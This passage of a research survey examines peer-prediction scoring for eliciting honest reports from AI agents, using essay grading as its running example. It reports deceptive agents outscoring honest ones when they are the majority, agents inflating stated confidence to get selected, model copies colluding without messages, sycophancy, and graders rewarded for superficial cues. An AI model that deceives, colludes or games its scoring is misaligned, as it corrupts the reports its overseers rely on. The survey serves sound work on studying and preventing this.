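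Essay grading is closer to the humanities than to mathematics. It is also harder to test, because an essay has no answer that a program could check, as every question in the dataset did. A developer who trained a grader on this score could see the score rise without knowing whether the grades had improved.

An agent's score also depends on which other agents are on the panel. With four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive agents scored lower than honest ones when only one agent was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest agents still scored higher when two agents were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Training on the score could therefore teach an honest model to imitate a deceptive majority.

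### A truth serum against sycophancy

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, a behavior known as *sycophancy*. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to reduce it.

The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and paired each with a user's opinion. During training, the model answered each question 64 times, and each time it also forecast what percentage of people would say "true". The 64 responses served as the panel, and training made the model more likely to give the responses that scored higher under the truth serum.

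On 100 test questions, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, changed its answer when the user expressed an opinion 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time afterwards. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without pressure fell by 2 percentage points.

The forecasts turned out to be essential. Suppose 25% of the responses follow the user. If the forecast for that answer is 30% in every response, following the user earns an information score of ln(0.25 / 0.30) = −0.18. If the forecast is 20%, it earns ln(0.25 / 0.20) = 0.22, and training encourages sycophancy. The prediction score pushes the forecasts towards the true share so that training doesn't keep encouraging it. Sycophancy rose at first in four of the five runs that used some part of the serum, as Mytsyk and colleagues had predicted, but each setup was run only once, so this could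 be chance.

They also tried parts of the serum and other rewards. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, on the test questions with the user's opinion included.

| Reward used in training | Change in answers switched | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
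| Witkowski and Parkes' adjusted forecast | +11 | −13 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The full serum reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the correct answers did, but some other results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Witkowski and Parkes designed their method to fix the original serum's problems in small groups, yet it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewards have to be higher for rarer answers, as they are in both truth serums. They acknowledge that noise could also explain the failure, because the adjusted forecast compares each response with only two others instead of all 64.

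The prediction score alone also reduced sycophancy, although it doesn't depend on the agent's own answer once the group's answers are fixed. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the model that it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected. Lehmann raised the same problem about experiments with people, where announcing the score may matter more than the score itself.

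Of the five models tested, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on these questions. Phi-3 eventually settled on one answer to nearly every question, whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. Once the forecasts match that answer too, every response scores 0, so training does not correct the problem. Mytsyk and colleagues had to look at the correct answers to choose a version of Phi-3 from before it settled on one answer.

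The method also uses a lot of computation. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers reduced switching to 1% with about one-eightieth as much. Essays don't have known answers to train on, but a developer could perhaps train a model to resist pressure on factual questions and hope that it also resists pressure when grading.

Even if it works, the serum rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Mytsyk and colleagues say that a model with mistaken beliefs would keep them. In the essay example, the serum might stop a model from raising a grade in response to a student's complaint, but it wouldn't make the model a better judge of essays.

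### Selecting models and answers

An asker who can't train the models can still use the scores to choose among them. This changes which models' reports the asker relies on, but not how honest or careful each model is.

Averaging scores over many questions distinguishes honest from deceptive models more reliably than using a single question. In Qiu and colleagues' best cases, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on about 80% of questions. If questions were independent, the honest version would win the majority of 25 questions more than 99.9% of the time. But when Mistral 7B was both the expert and the agent, the honest version won only 53% of questions, which under the same assumption would give it about a 62% chance of winning the majority of 25.

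In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adjust the agents' answers instead of discarding agents. One model answers factual questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant rule scores the judges on batches of eight questions.

After each round, the method changes the probabilities that each judge assigns to "correct" and "incorrect", without changing the model. It multiplies each probability by *e*^(*ηg*), where *g* is how fast the judge's score rises with that probability and *η* is a step size, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives "correct" a probability of 60%, *η* is 0.1, and *g* is 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The probability of "correct" rises to 65% after one round and would reach 92% after ten if *g* stayed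 the same.

The table shows accuracy before and after ten rounds on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects).

| Judge | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.9% → 85.0% | 62.7% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 57.2% → 86.2% | 42.4% → 69.0% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 59.8% → 86.0% | 46.2% → 68.7% |
| Majority vote | 70.7% → 87.0% | 50.8% → 70.7% |

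The large gains for the two weaker judges overstate the method's benefit, because an asker could have used Qwen2.5 alone. The final majority vote beat Qwen2.5's original accuracy by 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 8 points on MMLU. The judges don't re-examine the questions between rounds, so this improvement presumably comes from pooling their earlier conclusions, which makes the method closer to aggregation than to elicitation.

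It can't make up for the judges' lack of knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the final majority vote was right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The proofs require the judges to start out close to honest and to make independent errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that separate models make independent errors because they process each question separately, but they could still make the same mistakes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also limit the method to factual questions, so it is unclear how it would work on essays.

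### Whether learning agents become honest

Most proofs in peer prediction show that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that agents who start with a different strategy will reach it. This limitation matters for any method that adjusts a model step by step.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this question for two agents who work through a long series of items, each with two possible answers. In terms of the essay example, the agents earn scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the deduction uses the peer's grade on the previous essay. Before each essay, an agent chooses one of four strategies: report honestly, report the opposite, always write A, or always write B.

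A common requirement for a learning method is *no regret*, which means that the agent's average score eventually comes arbitrarily close to, or exceeds, what its best single strategy would have earned. Feng and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to ensure honest grading. Under any scoring rule that uses only a limited number of recent reports, two agents can both meet the requirement while following a fixed sequence of As and Bs that ignores the essays.

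They get a better result for agents that choose strategies according to accumulated scores. One example is the *multiplicative weights* method, which picks each strategy with probability proportional to *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is what that strategy would have earned so far and *β* controls how quickly the agent responds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues adjust probabilities using a method from the same family.

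Suppose half the essays are strong, so an honest agent with an honest peer scores an average of 0.125 points per essay. If *β* is 0.1, an agent that starts with no preference will be honest about 60% of the time after 100 essays and 99% of the time after 400, assuming average luck. When both agents learn, the process reinforces itself because each agent's honesty raises the average score the other gets for being honest.

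If both agents start by choosing among the four strategies at random, no strategy has an advantage at first, so which way the agents go depends on chance. Feng and colleagues prove that they end up either both honest or both reporting the opposite. A language model that already gives mostly honest answers should be much more likely to end up honest.

The proof requires that two As and two Bs each be more likely than either kind of disagreement. This condition holds if half the essays are strong, because two As then occur 36.5% of the time, two Bs 26.5%, and each kind of disagreement 18.5%. But if only one essay in ten is strong, two As occur 14.5% of the time and each kind of disagreement 20.5%, so the proof doesn't apply.

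A larger gap between the theory and a real language model is that the model has many more than four options. It could learn to grade by length, for example, and two models that did so would reinforce each other in the same way. The theory also assumes that an agent knows what every strategy would have earned, but a model in training gets scores only for the answers it gave.

### Describing the score in the prompt

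The easiest option is to tell the model how its reports will be scored. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how models respond to being told this. Six agents each found material for a web search and stated how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator then used the material from the two most confident agents.

The researchers first asked the agents for their confidence without any incentive, then asked again under different payoffs, keeping the material and evidence the same. When the prompt described a benefit from being selected, the agents' average confidence was 0.218 higher than in a second neutral report. Adding a proper scoring rule reduced the increase to 0.070.

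A proper scoring rule fails here because a confident report can now also earn the agent selection. Suppose an agent believes that its material has a 60% chance of being relevant, the cutoff for selection is 70%, and selection is worth 0.05 points. Reporting just over 70% lowers the agent's expected score under the quadratic rule by about 0.10² = 0.01 points, but gains it 0.05 points for being selected. The same would happen on a panel of essay graders if the asker gave more influence to the model that claimed to be most confident.

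One solution is to subtract the value of selection from the agent's reward, so that only the score is left. Zhou and colleagues tested this, along with a version that also penalizes agents for displacing better material. They gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the highest, and let the agents choose what to report.

| Payoffs described to the agents | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
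|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and proper score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection benefit and proper score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Same, minus the value of selection | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Same, with a charge for displacing others | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Agents with the calculator reported almost exactly what they believed when the payoffs rewarded honesty, but under the flawed payoffs they strayed further from their beliefs than agents without it. The calculator seems to have helped them pursue whatever the payoffs rewarded, which makes a mistake in the payoffs more harmful. The corrected payments also depend on knowing the value of selection. In simulations where the asker's estimate of this value was off by 5%, subtracting that estimate led to exactly the right selection about 15% of the time. Adding the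 charge for displacing others raised this to 46.5%.

These scores came from random checks of whether the material was relevant, so the experiment shows how models respond to scores in general, not to peer prediction. A calculator for peer prediction would have to give an agent that saw an A the probability that its peer would also report an A. The asker would need the table of how often each pair of grades occurs, and an error in the table could make lying appear to score higher than honesty. Without a calculator, a model may not detect that honesty scores higher, because the difference can be small. In the two-grade example, honesty beat lying by only about 0.01 points per essay under the forecasting method.

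A model may also report honestly for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied systems that assign people to schools or jobs according to the preferences they report. Language models reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did in comparable experiments. But the models weren't always more truthful under a system where lying can never help than under one where it sometimes can. So an asker who gets honest answers after describing a score should compare them with answers to a prompt that doesn't mention the score.

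### Outweighing a model's other aims

Even if a model can work out exactly how it is scored, another goal, such as pleasing the student, might influence its answers more. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider AI agents with their own aims and use peer prediction to make honesty serve the agents' interests anyway.

In their example, two agents each receive a high or a low signal. Half the time both signals are high, and otherwise one is high and the other is low. An agent with a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its peer also has one, while an agent with a low signal is certain that its peer has a high one.

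The asker scores the reports by Miller and colleagues' method, using the quadratic rule that counts the error on both outcomes. The average scores are as follows.

| Agent's signal | Reports honestly | Reports the other signal | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Low | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 |

If lying could gain an agent at most one point elsewhere, multiplying the score by 4.5 would cancel that gain, and a larger multiplier would make honesty strictly better. In the two-grade essay example, where the same rule gives honesty an advantage of only 0.02, the multiplier would have to be about 51. A large multiplier would cost money with human graders, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that it can be free with AI agents, because a reward in training is only a number.

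Still, a developer has to make the score larger relative to the model's other rewards. The training method that Mytsyk and colleagues used depends only on how the rewards within a group compare, so multiplying all of them by 50 would have no effect. A larger score also can't influence a model that follows an aim learned in earlier training and disregards a new reward described in its prompt.

Like Miller and colleagues' method, the construction requires the asker to know what an agent with each signal believes about its peers. Qiu and colleagues' method avoids this by having an expert model estimate the probabilities, but its scores are then only as good as those estimates.

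## Collusion and shared errors among agents

Agents can agree without having learned anything useful. They may coordinate on an answer because they are rewarded for agreeing, or they may honestly make the same mistake, such as taking ornate prose for good writing. Changing the rewards can discourage coordination, but it can't correct a mistake that the agents don't know they are making.

### Paid players who stopped telling the truth

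In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people would find an uninformative equilibrium. Participants recruited online played children who visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player privately receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player according to everyone's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check.

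Nearly 2,000 people took part. Those paid under peer prediction stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of the others' earlier claims. A comparison group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Everyone's bonus was their average payment over all rounds.

Under the first payment rule, a player who claimed M&M's earned $1.50 if a random peer also claimed M&M's and $0.10 otherwise. A player who claimed gummy bears earned $1.20 for a match and $0.30 otherwise. If their peers were honest, a player who drew M&M's could expect $0.92 from honesty and $0.67 from lying. But if everyone always claimed M&M's, everyone earned $1.50.

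| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Most common uninformative outcome | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All M&M's, 46% of games | 5% |
| Second | $0.98 | $1.50 | All gummy bears, 36% | Under 4% |
| Third | $0.90 | $0.80 | Random answers, 11% | None |
| Fourth | $0.50 | $0.15 | All M&M's, under 2% | None |

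Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. The second rule paid the same for either match, and players tended to settle on gummy bears, the more common sweet. Some players said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

The third and fourth rules paid a player the most for agreeing with most, but not all, of the other players. This largely stopped the players from all giving the same answer, but it didn't make them honest. Only 20% of players under the third rule and 16% under the fourth told the truth throughout, compared with two-thirds of those on the flat fee.

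Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit, because the payments were simple and players had many rounds to learn. The game also favoured the flat fee, because telling the truth took no effort. An essay grader paid a flat fee might not read the essay. Gao and colleagues add that playing repeatedly with the same people may have affected the results, and suggest reshuffling the groups every round.

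Newer rules don't reward players for always giving the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would have given honest players an average of 0.125 points per round and given no points to players who always claimed M&M's. But the third and fourth rules had also stopped rewarding identical answers, and that didn't lead to honest reports. If agents already report honestly and the task takes little effort, adding a score could make their reports worse.

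### Copies that coordinate without messages

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than different models can. Given the same prompt, they assign the same probability to each possible answer, so a copy can predict what another will do from what it would do itself. If a model gives an "A" 90% of the time regardless of the essay, two copies will give the same grade at least 81% of the time.

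In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions with no right answer, taken from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an option, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less.

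More reasoning didn't improve coordination. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option listed. An asker can therefore make coordination harder by showing each agent the options in a different order.

These experiments show that models wouldn't need to exchange messages to collude on a grading panel, but not that they would collude. An asker can look for collusion by giving the same essays to a second group of agents without mentioning a score. If the scored group's grades become more uniform than the other group's, the score is a likely cause. If both groups agree equally often, they may be right or may share a mistake.

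### Nine judges with two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families (two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

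Kohli then calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average, *φ*, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an *effective number of votes* for a panel of *k* judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average of the nine judges' votes is as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent votes. Adding similar judges helps little, because five already provide 1.96 effective votes and no number of them can provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

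To measure how much this lowered accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who matched the real judges' error rates on items of similar difficulty but erred independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. The real judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

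The results were similar on three other tasks, each with 1,000 items:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

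Other ways of combining the votes barely helped. On the first set, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gave the right answer only 72.2% of the time. Across the four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real majority and a majority of independent judges.

Some of the measured errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

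An asker with no answer key also can't tell which judge is best. On the first set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the majority was still 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

A test on legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

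Agreement among models can be more useful when there are many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models' consensus to choose among 12 answers that one model had written to each problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this method chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common of the 12 answers and 30.0% for having a single model check them. One likely reason is that a competition problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so models are less likely to agree on the same one.

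### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

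Models made similar errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An asker who chooses the best available models therefore tends to get a panel whose remaining mistakes overlap.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied judgements closer to essay grading. It compared three recent language model judges with JEV, the cheap judge mentioned earlier, which returns probabilities without written reasoning. The material judged included chatbot answers, dialogues and English learners' essays.

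On the essays, the judges' average agreement with one another was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human grades was only 0.18. Of the human grades, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels, while no judge in this group used those levels more than 4.2% of the time. An asker who saw only the models' grades might conclude that the essays were poor.

Rao and Callison-Burch also examined 84 errors in which JEV had been especially confident. The other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Combining the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone.

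The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Giving the judges sample essays for each level might help, though Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test this. Cheap judges aren't always this severe. A second one, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human raters' grades about as closely as the raters matched one another's, though why it did so remains unexplained.

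### Losing points for being right alone

Peer prediction can reward a shared mistake. Suppose half the essays in a batch are strong and half are weak. One agent on a panel of five grades every essay correctly. The other four are misled by ornate prose and misgrade the same 20% of essays, half of them strong and half weak.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two misled agents match on every essay and on half of all pairs of different essays, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against each other. The accurate agent matches them on only 80% of essays, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 against each of them. The table shows each agent's average score against all its peers.

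| Panel | Accurate agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accurate, 4 wrong on the same 20% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1 accurate, 4 wrong on separate random 20%s | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 accurate, 2 wrong on the same 20% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If the four agents' errors were independent, the accurate agent would score highest. When the others share the same error, the accurate agent scores lowest, and it could raise its score from 0.30 to 0.50 by copying them. An asker who removed the lowest scorer would lose the only reliable grader. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar reversal when deceptive agents outnumbered honest ones.

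A single judge has the same weakness when an asker treats its answers as the truth. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the correct answer.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

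*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a test that reveals some shared errors. The asker presents each agent with two opposite claims separately, such as "The restaurant can seat a party of twelve" and "The restaurant can't seat a party of twelve". Exactly one is true, so an agent that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two agents both accept both claims, they have made the same error. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often the two agents agree on something false.

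The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If two agents compare the same two sets of search results in both orders, and both prefer whichever set comes first each time, each agent has contradicted itself, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

In tests with 15 open-weight models on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. It misses cases in which both agents accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the answers alone can't distinguish such cases from correct agreement without further assumptions.

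A model's internal activity can also help identify shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used it to train a detector for false claims that two models had both accepted. The detector ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Among the 10% of accepted claims with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. An asker who uses models only through a commercial service usually can't see their internal activity.

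### How much variety helps

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

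Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two agents accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving both agents' error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another experiment, that share rose slightly.

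Changing the prompt is no more effective. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Giving agents new evidence has shown more promise. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Asking again with documents that argued against the consensus changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate without new documents changed none of 746 answers.

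A changed answer is best treated as a reason for review. Suppose 180 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong. If 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones change, 36 wrong answers and about 33 correct ones will change, while 144 wrong answers will stay the same.

An asker could also give the agents different evidence from the start. One agent might judge a restaurant from its floor plan, another from its menu and a third from customer reviews, so that a misleading review would affect only one of them. *Unanimously Wrong* added evidence only after the answers agreed, so it didn't test this arrangement. Agents with different evidence would also have more honest disagreements, which would lower their peer prediction scores. This remedy is harder to apply to essays because every grader needs to read the same text.

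### People who paste in a model's answers

Human raters should make different errors from AI agents, but only if they do the work themselves. If several raters paste in answers from the same chatbot, their reports will agree, and ordinary peer prediction may reward them for agreeing.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Correlated Agreement to this problem. The asker first has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a rater earns credit for giving the same answer as a peer to the same question, and loses credit when their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one.

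Suppose raters label online comments as toxic or acceptable. A rater who copies the labels of the asker's model calls every comment toxic that the model calls toxic. Among those comments, the rater is as likely to match a peer's label on a different comment as on the same one, so the average score is 0. Suppose instead that two careful people each call 60% of those comments toxic and agree on 70%. They would agree by chance on 52% of different comments, so they score 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. The method rewards them for information that the model's labels don't contain.

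Zhang and colleagues tested this on existing human labels by replacing some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows how often each score ranked a genuine rater above a cheater, where 50% is chance.

| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated Agreement | Adapted method |
|---|---|---|---|
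| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The adapted method improved on Correlated Agreement slightly for the comments and greatly for the chatbot answers. In the worst tenth of the chatbot tests, Correlated Agreement scored 43% or below, so it tended to rank cheaters above genuine raters. The adapted method's corresponding figure was 77%.

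The method works best when the asker uses the same model as the cheaters. Even then, two runs of one model can share patterns that a third run doesn't capture. Having the model's answers to half the questions was enough for the adapted method to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset and model. The main guarantee for realistic conditions covers only simple cheating, such as copying the model on some questions and answering honestly on others. It doesn't cover a rater who forms an opinion and then changes it after seeing the model's answer.

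The adapted method suits an asker who wants to know what people think. Its drawback for an asker who wants correct answers is that a careful rater earns little for agreeing with the model, even when the model is right.

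## Adding a few checked items

The agents' reports alone can't show whether a panel has graded essays by quality or by some other feature that all the agents notice. A trusted grader can find out, even by grading only one essay in twenty. These checks give the agents a reason to read carefully and show how often they are wrong.

### Why length can pay better than quality

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways an agent can grade. It can read carefully, which gives an imperfect impression of quality, or it can use a *low-effort cue* such as length, which looks the same to every agent.

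Suppose half the essays are strong, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. A careful agent judges quality correctly 80% of the time. Two careful agents then agree on 68% of essays and on 50% of pairs of different essays, so each scores the difference, 0.18, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two agents that give an A to every long essay always agree on the same essay and agree on 50% of pairs of different essays, so each scores 0.5. Paying more per point multiplies both payments by the same factor, so grading by length still earns more.

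The general argument has four steps:

1. An asker who doesn't know how the agents' impressions are distributed has only their reports to go on.
2. If a scoring rule can elicit two kinds of information, one of them pays at least as well as the other.
3. The better-paid kind could be length and the other could be quality, so the rule can't guarantee that honest grading pays best.
4. If reading takes effort and checking the length doesn't, even equal scores leave the agents better off grading by length.

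This proves that every such rule fails in some situations. Honest grading still earns a higher reward than grading by length if careful readers agree with one another strongly enough.

### Paying for a match with the trusted grade

The simplest remedy is to pay a flat fee for most essays and have the trusted grader assess a random share *p* of them. On those essays, an agent earns a bonus *B* if its grade matches the trusted one. If careful grading costs *c* and raises the chance of a match by *d*, it is worthwhile when

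*pBd* > *c*

In the example, reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, so *d* is 0.3. If *c* is 1 and the asker checks 5% of essays, *B* must be above 1 / (0.05 × 0.3), or about 67.

| Share of essays checked | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 333 |
| 5% | 67 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 50% | 7 |

At each of these thresholds, a careful agent's bonuses average 2.67 per essay. Fewer checks make the bonuses vary more but don't raise their average. Fewer checks also require larger bonuses, so a teacher who can award at most 20 points must check more than a sixth of the essays.

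Careful grading is now an agent's best choice whatever the other agents do. Replacing the flat fee for unchecked essays with a peer prediction score could reward good work on those essays too, but it would also reward agreement on length. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, at 67 per point, the asker has to check about 54% of the essays before honest grading pays the agents more than grading by length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than any of the peer methods they examined. They considered only methods that work without a known prior, including an early form of Correlated Agreement.

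The result depends on several assumptions. Agents care only about their average reward, use the same approach for every essay and can't tell which essays the grader will check. The asker wants as few checks as possible and doesn't mind how large the rewards are, which is reasonable for points or training rewards but not for cash. The trusted grader can make random errors but must not be biased.

Careful reading must also predict the trusted grade better than the cue does. If long essays tend to be better, and length alone matches the trusted grade 70% of the time, *d* falls to 0.1 and the bonus has to exceed 200. If length predicts the grade as well as careful reading does, no bonus will make agents read carefully, but the asker doesn't need them to.

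### The case for peer scores

The comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction, because it requires agents to earn more by grading honestly than they would if they all graded by length. If the agents already grade honestly, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can keep them reading without any checks by paying about 5.6 per point, since 0.18 × 5.6 just exceeds the reading cost of 1. A smaller payment is enough when the reading cost is low, as it often is for a language model.

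Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, defend peer prediction on similar grounds. They rate a peer method by the share of items that a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate agents equally well. They cite earlier simulations in which peer methods were competitive with checking 20% of tasks, provided agents were already making a reasonable effort. Peer methods could therefore save a lot of money if one expert costs more than several ordinary graders. However, their model assumes that agents report what they see and that their errors are independent, so agents have no shared cue to coordinate on. The paper supports using peer scores to maintain effort, but it doesn't solve the problem of length.

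A trusted grade may also be unavailable. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, note that it can be impossible to check a subjective essay grade or one person's experience at a restaurant. They accept that cues are a serious problem. In their example, agents judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time and its writing style 90% of the time, and they always judge its length correctly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, agents would earn 0.08 for reporting quality, 0.32 for style and 0.5 for length, so they would earn the most for the least useful information.

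The solution relies on careful agents knowing what careless ones would say. Someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa probably also knows that most people would guess Florida. The asker therefore invites each agent to report its own grade and, optionally, the grade it would expect from someone who looked only at the grammar. The asker then pays more for information that is harder to obtain. The asker has to know in advance which cues agents might use and how those cues relate to quality, unless the batch is large enough to learn this from the reports. A language model could easily supply the extra grades, but no one has tested whether paying for them would make it read more carefully.

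### Spot checks in classrooms

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students who graded one another's homework. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of the students were giving top marks to everything they reviewed. Diligent reviewers received low marks for accuracy because they disagreed with the majority.

In their first remedy, the instructor also grades some submissions. If a student has reviewed one of these, her reviewing mark depends on how close she came to the instructor's grade. Otherwise it depends on how close she came to the other students' average. To keep errors within a tolerance *σ*, the probability that a student faces a check must exceed

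√(*C* / *ασ*²)

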